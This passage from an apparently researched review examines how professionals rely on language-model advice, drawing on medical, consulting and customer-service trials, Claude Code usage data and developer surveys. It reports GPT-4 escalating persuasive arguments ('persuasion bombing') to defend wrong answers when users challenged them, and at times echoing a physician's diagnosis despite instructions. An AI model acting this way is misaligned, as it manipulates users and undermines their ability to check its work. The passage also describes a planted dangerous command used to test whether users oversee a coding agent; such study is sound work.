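The physicians who answered first recorded their opinions both before and after seeing the model's advice. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Where scores fell, the physician probably replaced something right with something wrong. If so, the advice improved about four cases for every one it made worse, a much better ratio than planted errors would produce.

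Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. epocrates, a clinical reference service, describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis of overrides explains why. When the model is right in most disagreements, a person with little skill at choosing when to override it will make more wrong overrides than right ones, and so do worse than the model.

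More work will fall into that second category as models improve. Goh et al. and Everett et al. both tested versions of GPT-4, which developers have since replaced with much more capable models. If physicians override a newer model as often as before, and with as little regard for whether it is right, they now reject more correct advice.

### Consultants and a task that misled the model

The largest experiment of this kind, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to use it. *Organization Science* formally published the study in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

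About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new product, a task that suited the model. As first reported in 2023, those with GPT-4 finished 12% more of the subtasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work over 40% higher in quality.

The others advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in. They had notes from interviews with staff and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right recommendation, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview.

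Because one group worked without AI, these figures show that having the model caused errors. Of the consultants who would have been right alone, at least 14.5 of every 84.5, or about one in six, must have answered wrongly because they had the model. Among those who also got the overview, the share was at least 29%. The true shares could be higher, since the model may have helped a few consultants who would otherwise have been wrong.

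The overview seems to have made the consultants' results worse, perhaps because learning to prompt the model made them more confident in its output. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain than the difference between either of them and the group without AI. The trial also tested only one brief lesson, so it provides little evidence about longer training that includes practice at catching errors.

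The researchers chose the brand task because they expected the model to fail at it. BCG wrote in its own account that they knew GPT-4 was likely to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. The loss of 14 to 24 points is therefore an estimate for a known weakness of the model, not for consulting work in general. Each person did only one of the two tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether a consultant would rely on the model less for analysis than for brainstorming. It does show that many consultants relied on the model for analysis when they should not have, although they could do the work themselves.

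### Checking an answer by asking the model

Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants questioned GPT-4 about answers they doubted during a business problem-solving task. The study included 244 consultants (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*), and the analysis centred on 72 who tried to validate the model's output (Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*).

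GPT-4 often produced arguments for its answer instead of correcting it, and these arguments grew more intense as the consultants pushed back harder. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes appeals to logic, trust and emotion, as well as long runs of unrequested data and analysis. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Steyvers and colleagues similarly suggest that after a model gives an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it.

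The study had no comparison group that received a plain reply to the same challenge, so it can't show how many consultants the extra arguments persuaded, or whether those consultants would have kept the wrong answer anyway. The 72 consultants may also differ from the rest, who might have checked the figures in the spreadsheet without telling the model.

In other conversations, GPT-4 gave way when challenged. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it described a patient as having a fever, but when a physician objected, it immediately and correctly agreed that 99.6 °F did not count as one. The researchers also found that the model's supposedly independent analysis sometimes followed the diagnosis the physician had entered, despite instructions to disregard it. Whether a model defends wrong answers or gives way to wrong objections, its reaction to a challenge is little evidence of who is right. Asking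 "are you sure?" takes seconds, but it is a poor check if it rarely exposes an error. Walsh advises professionals to validate answers outside the chat, which for the brand task would have meant going back to the interview notes.

### Does expertise protect?

Specialists should be better at telling right advice from wrong, because they have more knowledge of their own to check it against. The study usually cited is one of mammography by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not involve a language model. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though the drop was smaller among the most experienced.

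Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with text from a language model. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast-imaging reports written by GPT-4 Turbo, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw one version of each case. The table gives the share of correct classifications in the mammography study and of correct decisions about next steps in the study of residents.

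| Readers | Right advice | Wrong advice | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Written reports: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Written reports: residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

The senior residents, who were still in training, resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists did, probably because the tasks differed. A written report spells out the findings, so a resident who knows the rules can work out the answer and see that the estimate is absurd. Radiologists have to interpret a mammogram first, and a suggestion can influence what they think is there. They had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made them less careful, since a good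 record strongly increased reliance in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

The senior residents noticed the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's figure was 5 out of 5 when it was sound and 1 when it was wrong, while the junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. The senior residents' decisions were about as accurate with wrong estimates as with sound ones, which would also be true if they had ignored the AI. Without a group that saw no estimate, there is no way to tell whether the sound ones helped them. The junior residents did worst on malignant cases, where correct management fell from 92% to 48% when the AI gave a low risk. With ten residents in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is large.

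Both studies have the same weakness as Qazi and colleagues' trial, because the drop in performance from right to wrong advice combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoids this problem. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, a tool built on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses based on the conversation as it went on. In the rest, the tool's suggestions were recorded but hidden from the physician, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistakes as the tool without seeing its suggestions.

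Physicians often reached the tool's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. Without the hidden condition, all 57% would have been attributed to the tool. The adjusted difference was 17 points and not statistically significant (P = 0.09), so the true effect could be anything from zero to very large.

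The same counts give a rough estimate of discrimination. If the tool was right in all the other consultations, physicians matched its right suggestions 82% of the time when they could see them and 64% when they could not. By the earlier control-group method, showing right suggestions raised agreement by 18 of a possible 36 percentage points, a hit rate of about 49%. Showing wrong suggestions raised it by 17 of a possible 60, a false-alarm rate of about 28%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.6. The physicians seem to have taken up right suggestions more readily than wrong ones, though the samples are too small to be sure.

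Overall, the tool helped. After adjustment, the physician's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because the physicians without it could not look anything up. One of the three researchers also works for the company that makes the tool.

The benefit went mainly to the weaker physicians. Those in the lowest quarter for unaided accuracy gained about 35 points, while those in the highest quarter gained nothing measurable. The tool also raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. These differences are probably overestimated. The researchers ranked physicians by the same unaided consultations that served as the comparison, and each physician had only 5 to 13 of them. A physician who happened to do badly in those few would be classed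 as weak and then seem to improve with the tool. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore treat the result as a hypothesis.

Studies of other groups loosely fit the pattern. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a study of 185 medical students, the weakest students gained the most from a chatbot, but the students could not reliably tell whether it had helped or harmed them. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in benefit between intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians, but says its 42 participants were too few to detect one.

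Expertise may also make professionals less likely to accept correct advice. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies of algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. An expert who dismisses every suggestion avoids the model's errors but doesn't benefit from its correct answers. Trials with language models don't yet confirm that expertise has this effect. In Goh and colleagues' trial, fully qualified physicians gained 0.5 points from GPT-4 and those still in training gained 3, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero or from the other. In Everett and colleagues' trial, years of experience made no measurable difference.

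Expertise therefore seems to protect specialists well against wrong advice when they can work out the answer from what is on the page, but less well when the evidence itself is hard to interpret. Seniority is only a rough guide to which case applies, because many of the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence fall outside their specialty. For example, a senior cardiologist asking about a skin condition may be closer to a junior resident than to an expert.

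### Law, finance and software

There seem to be no published trials in which researchers gave practising lawyers, finance professionals or software developers a mix of right and wrong advice from a language model and measured which advice they accepted. The closest evidence for finance comes from the consulting experiment, whose brand task involved financial data, and the credit-rating studies, which tested mostly students and used a statistical system instead of a language model. In law, court records of invented citations show that overreliance happens, but not how often lawyers catch such errors or reject sound research.

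The medical results may not generalize, because some advice is harder to check than other advice. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in reading scans than in open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can inspect a flagged spot in moments, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez notes that this explanation is still a hypothesis. Randomized trials do show a benefit in reading scans. In a Swedish screening programme with over 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand.

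If it is right, programmers with good automated tests should accept fewer wrong answers than physicians do, at least for the faults the tests cover. Lawyers should catch invented cases more often than real cases that the model has misdescribed. A trial could plant both kinds of error in a legal research memo at a realistic rate, say one in twenty, and compare lawyers who receive the memo with lawyers who do the research themselves. The trial would need many more participants than the medical trials had, because each lawyer would see few errors.

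## Usage records from deployed tools

Most of the trials in the previous section lasted an hour or two, and the participants knew researchers were studying them. Employers and software companies have records of people's ordinary use of language models over weeks or months. These records can show whether reliance changes with experience, but few show whether the model was right.

### Customer service at Alibaba

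Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, collected unusually informative records when it introduced an AI assistant in 2024. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 of its customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job. The workers answered messages about refunds, exchanges and other order problems on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. For four weeks, about half of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem in one line of text and proposed a solution in another. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

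Workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and about four times in five they sent it without edits. Among workers, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, the share of chats with an unedited suggestion grew steadily, while the share with an edited one stayed about the same. Workers may have learned that most suggestions needed no changes, or they may have begun to read them less closely.

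Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which suggestions were right. Ni and colleagues had no independent record of that, so they used a rough substitute. At the end of every chat, the worker had to choose a category for the customer's problem, such as refund or repair. The researchers used keywords to assign each suggestion to a category, and counted the suggestion as fitting if its category matched the worker's. Workers used suggestions in 22.8% of chats where the suggestions fitted and 19.1% of chats where they did not.

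These figures, treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.13, where 0 means accepting right and wrong suggestions equally often. Combined with the overall rate of use, they also imply that about 69% of the suggestions workers used fitted, compared with about 65% of all suggestions, which is the share expected if workers had picked at random.

The table divides the workers into fifths by their average customer rating before the experiment. The last two columns give the sensitivity and criterion implied by the rates of use. A positive criterion means the group leaned towards rejecting suggestions.

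| Customer rating before the experiment | Used fitting suggestions | Used other suggestions | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Second fifth | 26.7% | 22.6% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Middle fifth | 23.1% | 19.7% | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Fourth fifth | 19.1% | 16.0% | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| All workers | 22.8% | 19.1% | 0.13 | 0.81 |

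The highest-rated workers used about half as many suggestions as the lowest-rated ones, but they were hardly better at choosing when to use them. Skill seems to have made them more reluctant to use the assistant in general.

Fit is an imperfect proxy for accuracy, and its errors could bias the result in either direction. About 77% of the problems were refunds, so a suggestion could match the category and still propose the wrong step. Ni and colleagues also counted a suggestion as a misfit if it contained none of their keywords, and usually if it was a general line such as "How may I help you?", which is often harmless to send. These errors would make workers look less selective than they were. But a worker who followed a wrong diagnosis may have recorded the same wrong category at the end of the chat, so the wrong suggestion would count as a fit. Workers may also have used some fitting suggestions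 only because they had already reached the same diagnosis, and the records do not show what they thought before seeing the suggestions.

Even if the workers were as unselective as the figures suggest, this may have done little harm. They took about six to eight seconds to decide on a suggestion, and a customer who receives a wrong diagnosis can object at once, so more careful reading might not have been worth the time. Workers also left more than three-quarters of the fitting suggestions unused. This could be underreliance, because the assistant helped workers diagnose problems faster, but workers who already knew what to type would have lost little by typing it themselves.

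The assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale but did not change how often they came back with the same problem within three days. Alibaba's rules limited which solutions workers could offer, so a better diagnosis could not always lead to a better outcome.

Ni and colleagues report that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated workers and lowered them by 0.28 among the highest-rated. They think the decline occurred because the assistant disrupted the highest-rated workers' routines, which would mean that a tool can make work worse even if nobody accepts a wrong answer. Each worker handled several chats at once, and the highest-rated ones spent more time away from a given chat when they used the assistant. The researchers doubt that overreliance explains the decline, because these workers used relatively few suggestions and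 were no less selective than others.

Both effects on ratings may be overestimates. The 0.81-point gain nearly equals the raw rise in the lowest-rated workers' scores, from 2.18 to 2.98. Workers selected for an unusually bad or good month tend to score closer to their average in the next one, even without any help. The controls listed in the paper do not include a separate trend for each group, which would have removed this effect.

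The records also differ from workers' own accounts of how pressure affected their reliance. Five months after the experiment, Alibaba surveyed 834 workers anonymously, and 67% said they tended to follow the assistant during peak hours or when their workload was high. But during the experiment, the same worker was slightly less likely to use a suggestion when handling more chats at once, by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat. Habits may have changed between the experiment and the survey, and a busy hour can be tiring for reasons other than the number of open chats.

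### Adherence over time in technical support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. The workers gave technical support to businesses, in longer and more complex conversations than Taobao's.

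Adherence averaged 38% in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, according to *First study of whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This is well above Alibaba's 21.5%, but the two studies measured adherence differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a worker as following a suggestion if she clicked to copy it or typed something very similar. They therefore counted a worker who would have written much the same reply anyway, while the Alibaba study would not have.

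Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers followed the assistant's suggestions more over time, and that those who followed them more closely had larger productivity gains. The simplest explanation is that following good suggestions helped. But nobody assigned workers to follow more or fewer suggestions, so those who followed more may also have been the ones whose customers had problems that the assistant handled well. They would have had good reason to follow it more, and they would have gained more too. In that case, reliance was tracking usefulness. Even the fifth of workers who followed it least became 10% more productive, perhaps because they learned from suggestions that they read but did not send.

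Software outages provide some evidence that users learned from the assistant. When it stopped working, people who had used it were still more productive than before its introduction, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. People who had copied bad advice without thinking would probably not have improved, so at least part of the rise in adherence to its suggestions was probably justified.

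The case is weaker for the most skilled workers, who became slightly faster while the quality of their work fell slightly. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes a finding from the paper that these workers also increased their adherence over time. If people relied on a tool according to how much it improved on their own judgement, this group should have had the least reason to use it more. They may have accepted slightly lower quality in return for speed, or they may not have noticed the decline. Workers can see how many conversations they finish in an hour, but a small fall in quality is hard to detect from one conversation to the next.

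### Coding agents: earned trust or habit?

Many programmers now use coding agents, in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands with little supervision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells one called Claude Code. Until August 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the stretches of work it does between a user's messages), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as users gradually coming to trust the agent, and the rise in interruptions as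 a sign that experienced users still monitor it, stepping in when needed instead of approving every step.

Other records from the company support this interpretation. Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which looks like reliance rising with accuracy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people who knew more about the task delegated more. Each instruction from a user rated as an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in verifiable success.

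In both analyses, though, Claude itself rated the success of the sessions and the expertise of the users from the same transcripts. The expertise ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly could have made the user look more expert.

The rise in automatic approval may also come partly from a change in which users remain in the data. Suppose that 800 cautious users approve everything in 10% of their sessions and 200 enthusiasts do so in 60%, for an average of 20%. If all the enthusiasts but only 133 of the cautious users reach 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is 40%, even though no one's behavior has changed. To rule this out, an analyst would have to follow the same people over time.

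Interruptions are also weak evidence that users are catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so part of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals that were not counted.

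Users' reliance also differed between kinds of decisions. In the sessions that Anthropic analysed, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. This could be an example of functional specificity, if Claude is better at writing code than at choosing what to build. The difference could also arise because users have to tell any programmer, however good, what they want.

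Usage records give mixed evidence on whether people supervise Claude more closely on the most complex tasks, where Anthropic says it struggles most. In other companies' agents built on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, or because complex tasks come from more experienced users. In Claude Code, however, users interrupted more often as tasks became more complex.

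### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which the company sees as a sign that many were clicking without reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. But a plan is easier to read than a command, and people may reject a plan that contains no error because they want something different.

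The approval rate alone cannot show that users relied on the agent too much. If at least 97% of the requests were safe, approving that many could be right. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much time it takes and how much it saves. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 10 seconds and always exposes a dangerous command, and that each dangerous command would take eight hours to repair. Reading every request is then worthwhile if more than one in 2,880 is dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many requests were dangerous. The rate also leaves out many of the least cautious users, because a quarter of sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

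The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the system would not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. If the testers approved 97% of safe commands, matching the overall approval rate among users, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2.

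This decline is the best evidence for habit in Anthropic's records. It may be exaggerated, because testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so a damaging command couldn't harm anything of their own. Programmers who could lose their own files might read commands more carefully.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in both interpretations. In February 2026, it described the rise in automatic approval as growing trust and argued against rules that would require people to approve every action. In August, it described manual approval as habitual while announcing that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default. That check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had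 not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Trust and habit can also operate together. A programmer who has seen hundreds of harmless commands can reasonably conclude that the next is probably safe. If she then stops reading them, her reliance fits the agent's average accuracy, but she will miss an unsafe one. The planted command tested whether programmers could spot such an exception, while the trend in automatic approval mostly reflects how accurate they think the agent is on average.

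### Visible checking in chats

Users' replies to answers in ordinary chat records are another sign of reliance. Biswas and Lin analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user continued without visible doubt.

This rate is weak evidence about calibration, because the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right. If 10% of the answers were wrong, users questioned nearly three times as many answers as were wrong, but they could still have missed most of the errors. The users were also members of the public, not necessarily professionals at work.

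The rate may understate checking, since someone who looked up a fact elsewhere and then continued the conversation would count as accepting the answer. The data also exclude answers the user never replied to, including the last answer in each conversation. But the rate could instead be too high, since about two-thirds of the exchanges came from conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, perhaps because something surprising happened in them. Users questioned 30.3% of answers in those conversations and 25.2% in a second set, from users who had agreed to have their chats collected. A language model labelled the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for checking and disputing, but no one measured how many cases the model missed.

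Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Users who had just questioned one answer were more likely to question the next, but much of this pattern disappeared when Biswas and Lin accounted for differences between conversations. Doubting one answer therefore seems to have done little by itself to make users more careful with the next. Similarly, in a laboratory study by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback rejected bad advice but did not become warier of the adviser.

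In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) studied a sample of 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced a finished item, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely than users in the others to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1).

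We would expect this pattern if confident style drives reliance, because a finished document looks more authoritative than a few lines of chat. Anthropic suggests this explanation, but also that factual precision may matter less in designing an app than in answering a question, and that users may test the result outside the conversation. Running a program is usually a better check than asking the model about it, so users who ask fewer questions could be checking better. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same content, with the same errors, either as plain chat or as a formatted document.

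### A chatbot's reports and doctors' notes

In medicine, researchers have looked for signs of reliance in the records doctors write. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

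The researchers then tested whether a statistical classifier could identify from a doctor's notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing. They found no measurable difference between the notes for patients who had used the chatbot and those who had not in diagnosis, tests, treatment or the other areas they examined, and concluded that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's output.

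That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The researchers deliberately made copying difficult by displaying the report on the patient's phone, so the trial cannot show what doctors would do with a report they could paste into their notes. Many of the notes were also blank. A classifier can detect adoption only if the chatbot's reports differ from what doctors would have written without them.

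The chatbot's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and agreement on medical history and tests was similar. They disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases in any of these areas, and in the rest the notes were blank. So when a doctor wrote something down, it nearly always agreed with the chatbot. The doctor may have followed the report or reached the same view independently. To tell which, the trial would have needed the chatbot to write hidden reports for the control group too, as the tool in the Madrid trial did when its suggestions were switched off.

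Other results suggest that the reports did affect the doctors. Those who received one spent about 15 seconds reading it, but their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes in the control group. In questionnaires, 63 of the 111 specialists both called the chatbot useful for their decisions and named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. A doctor can rely on a report to decide what to ask, or what not to ask, without this showing in the notes.

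### Why accuracy is missing from the records

A company may record that a worker accepted a suggestion but never learn the result, for example when a patient sees a different doctor at the next visit. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether people used or discarded the code from a session.

When usage records include a measure of success, it often depends on the user's own judgement. Anthropic's signs of a verified success include passing automated tests, but also the user saving the code to the project or saying that the work is done. A programmer who wrongly trusts the agent will save bad code and say that the work is done, which can make the agent look more accurate than it is. The categories that Alibaba's workers recorded have the same problem.

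Without an independent measure of accuracy, a rise in use could reflect either better judgement or less care. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions a month, of which 650 are right. In the first month, workers use 200 at random, so 130 are right and 70 wrong. By the third month, they use 300. If they have learned to recognise good suggestions, all 100 additional suggestions might be right, for a total of 230 right and 70 wrong. If they have only become less careful, they might use 195 right suggestions and 105 wrong ones. In both cases, the logged rate of use would rise from 20% to 30%.

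The edit rate has the same weakness, and it also counts changing a greeting as much as correcting a refund amount.

Usage records are more informative when a tool's accuracy changes on a known date, such as the release of a better model. If reliance tracks accuracy, it should rise soon after the release, particularly for the tasks on which the tool has improved most. Anthropic's data allow a rough test. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models appeared, and Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause. The product was also changing, and users may have been giving it harder tasks. However, better models could also produce a smooth rise if users took time to discover what each one could do.

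## Surveys and interviews with professionals

Usage records show what professionals did with a model's output, but researchers usually need surveys or interviews to learn what they thought of it. Some surveys repeat the same questions every year, so their results can be compared with the models' improvement over the same period.

### Programmers' trust and use since 2023

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. The table's figures for use up to 2025 come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The distrust figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), and most of the rest come from Tech.co's *Survey*. The 2023 trust and distrust figures come from that year's published results.

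| Year | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of the output | Distrust it | View AI tools favourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 27% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | 83% | question changed | question changed | 62% |

Sources give two figures for developers' trust in AI output in 2025, 29% and 33%. Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also quotes the 33% from the survey's results, which includes 3% who "highly" trust it. The 29% probably counts only those who "somewhat" trust it, because subtracting the 3% from 33% leaves about 30%, and subtracting a similar share from 2024's 43% leaves the blog's 40%. Trust fell by about 10 points on either count.

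The neutral answer introduced in 2025 can't explain the fall in trust, although the retrospective says it redistributed some responses. Subtracting the published shares for trust and distrust leaves 26% of respondents who neither trusted nor distrusted AI output in 2024 and only 21% in 2025, so people moved out of the middle and towards distrust.

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked programmers when they would still turn to a person if AI could do most coding, and 75% chose the option for when they don't trust AI's answers. The press release misreports this as three quarters of users not trusting AI answers, but only 46% expressed distrust when asked directly.

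Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how much people trust AI output "as part of your workflow". Of 14,304 respondents, 48.0% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, 16.3% for many tasks but not important decisions, 16.3% for low-risk tasks only, and 6.6% for many tasks including important decisions. Another 12.3% said they do not trust it for most work tasks.

Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and reports that over 87% now have some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before. The comparison is not valid, because a programmer who distrusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025 could say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can verify it, without having changed her mind. Attitudes to AI tools, which the company measured in a similar way in both years, hardly changed. Favourable views rose from 59.7% to 62.0% and unfavourable ones from 20.4% to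 21.5%.

The rise in use from 79% to 83% is also uncertain because the survey question changed. Respondents had previously said whether they used AI in their "development process", but in 2026 they ticked the kinds of tools they used in their role at work, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The 2026 figure, which Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) quotes from the survey, counts people who use at least one AI tool.

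Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, which could bias the trend in the survey's results as well as their level. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers. Programmers whom AI serves well therefore have less reason than those with doubts to visit the site and see the survey. Responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026.

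The mix of countries also affects average trust, because 56% of Indian respondents trusted AI tools in 2025, compared with 22% of German respondents. If Germans replaced Indians in a tenth of the sample, average trust would fall by 3.4 points even if nobody changed their mind. The whole 10-point fall would require a much larger shift in the mix.

### Less trust in better models

Coding models improved greatly over these years. When SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, appeared in October 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the problems. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 fixed 72.5% of a checked subset. The subset is easier and the later model had better tools for working with code, but these differences can't account for most of the rise.

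Stated trust fell between 2024 and 2025, when it should have risen if it simply followed accuracy. Sceptics starting to use the tools may explain part of the fall, but are unlikely to explain all of it. If the trust figures describe users, and everyone who used AI in 2024 remained as trusting as before, the rise in use from 62% to 79% would have left trust among users at about 34% even if none of the newcomers trusted the output.

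People may also have given the better models harder work. For example, a programmer in 2024 might ask a model only for small functions, and it might get 80% of them right. A year later, a new model might get 90% of small functions right and 60% of large features, which the old model could hardly attempt. If she now asks for equal numbers of each, the new model succeeds 75% of the time. She could reasonably report less trust in its output even though it is better than the old model at both tasks. Stack Overflow's figures can't show whether this happened, because the company did not ask about the same task each year.

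A third possibility is that early users trusted the models too much and later corrected themselves. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model at first and relied on it less after seeing it fail. Programmers see failures more often than most professionals do. The surveys can't show whether 43% or 33% was nearer the right level, because they measured how many people trusted the models and not how often the models were right.

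### Employees who do not evaluate the output

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Its best-known finding is that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) describe these people once as employees who rely on language models' output without verifying it and once as employees who trust it without checking. Both descriptions change the finding, because the survey covered AI in general and people can skip a check without trusting the answer. "Evaluating" is also broader than "verifying", since a tax lawyer who recognises an answer as correct has evaluated it without looking anything up.

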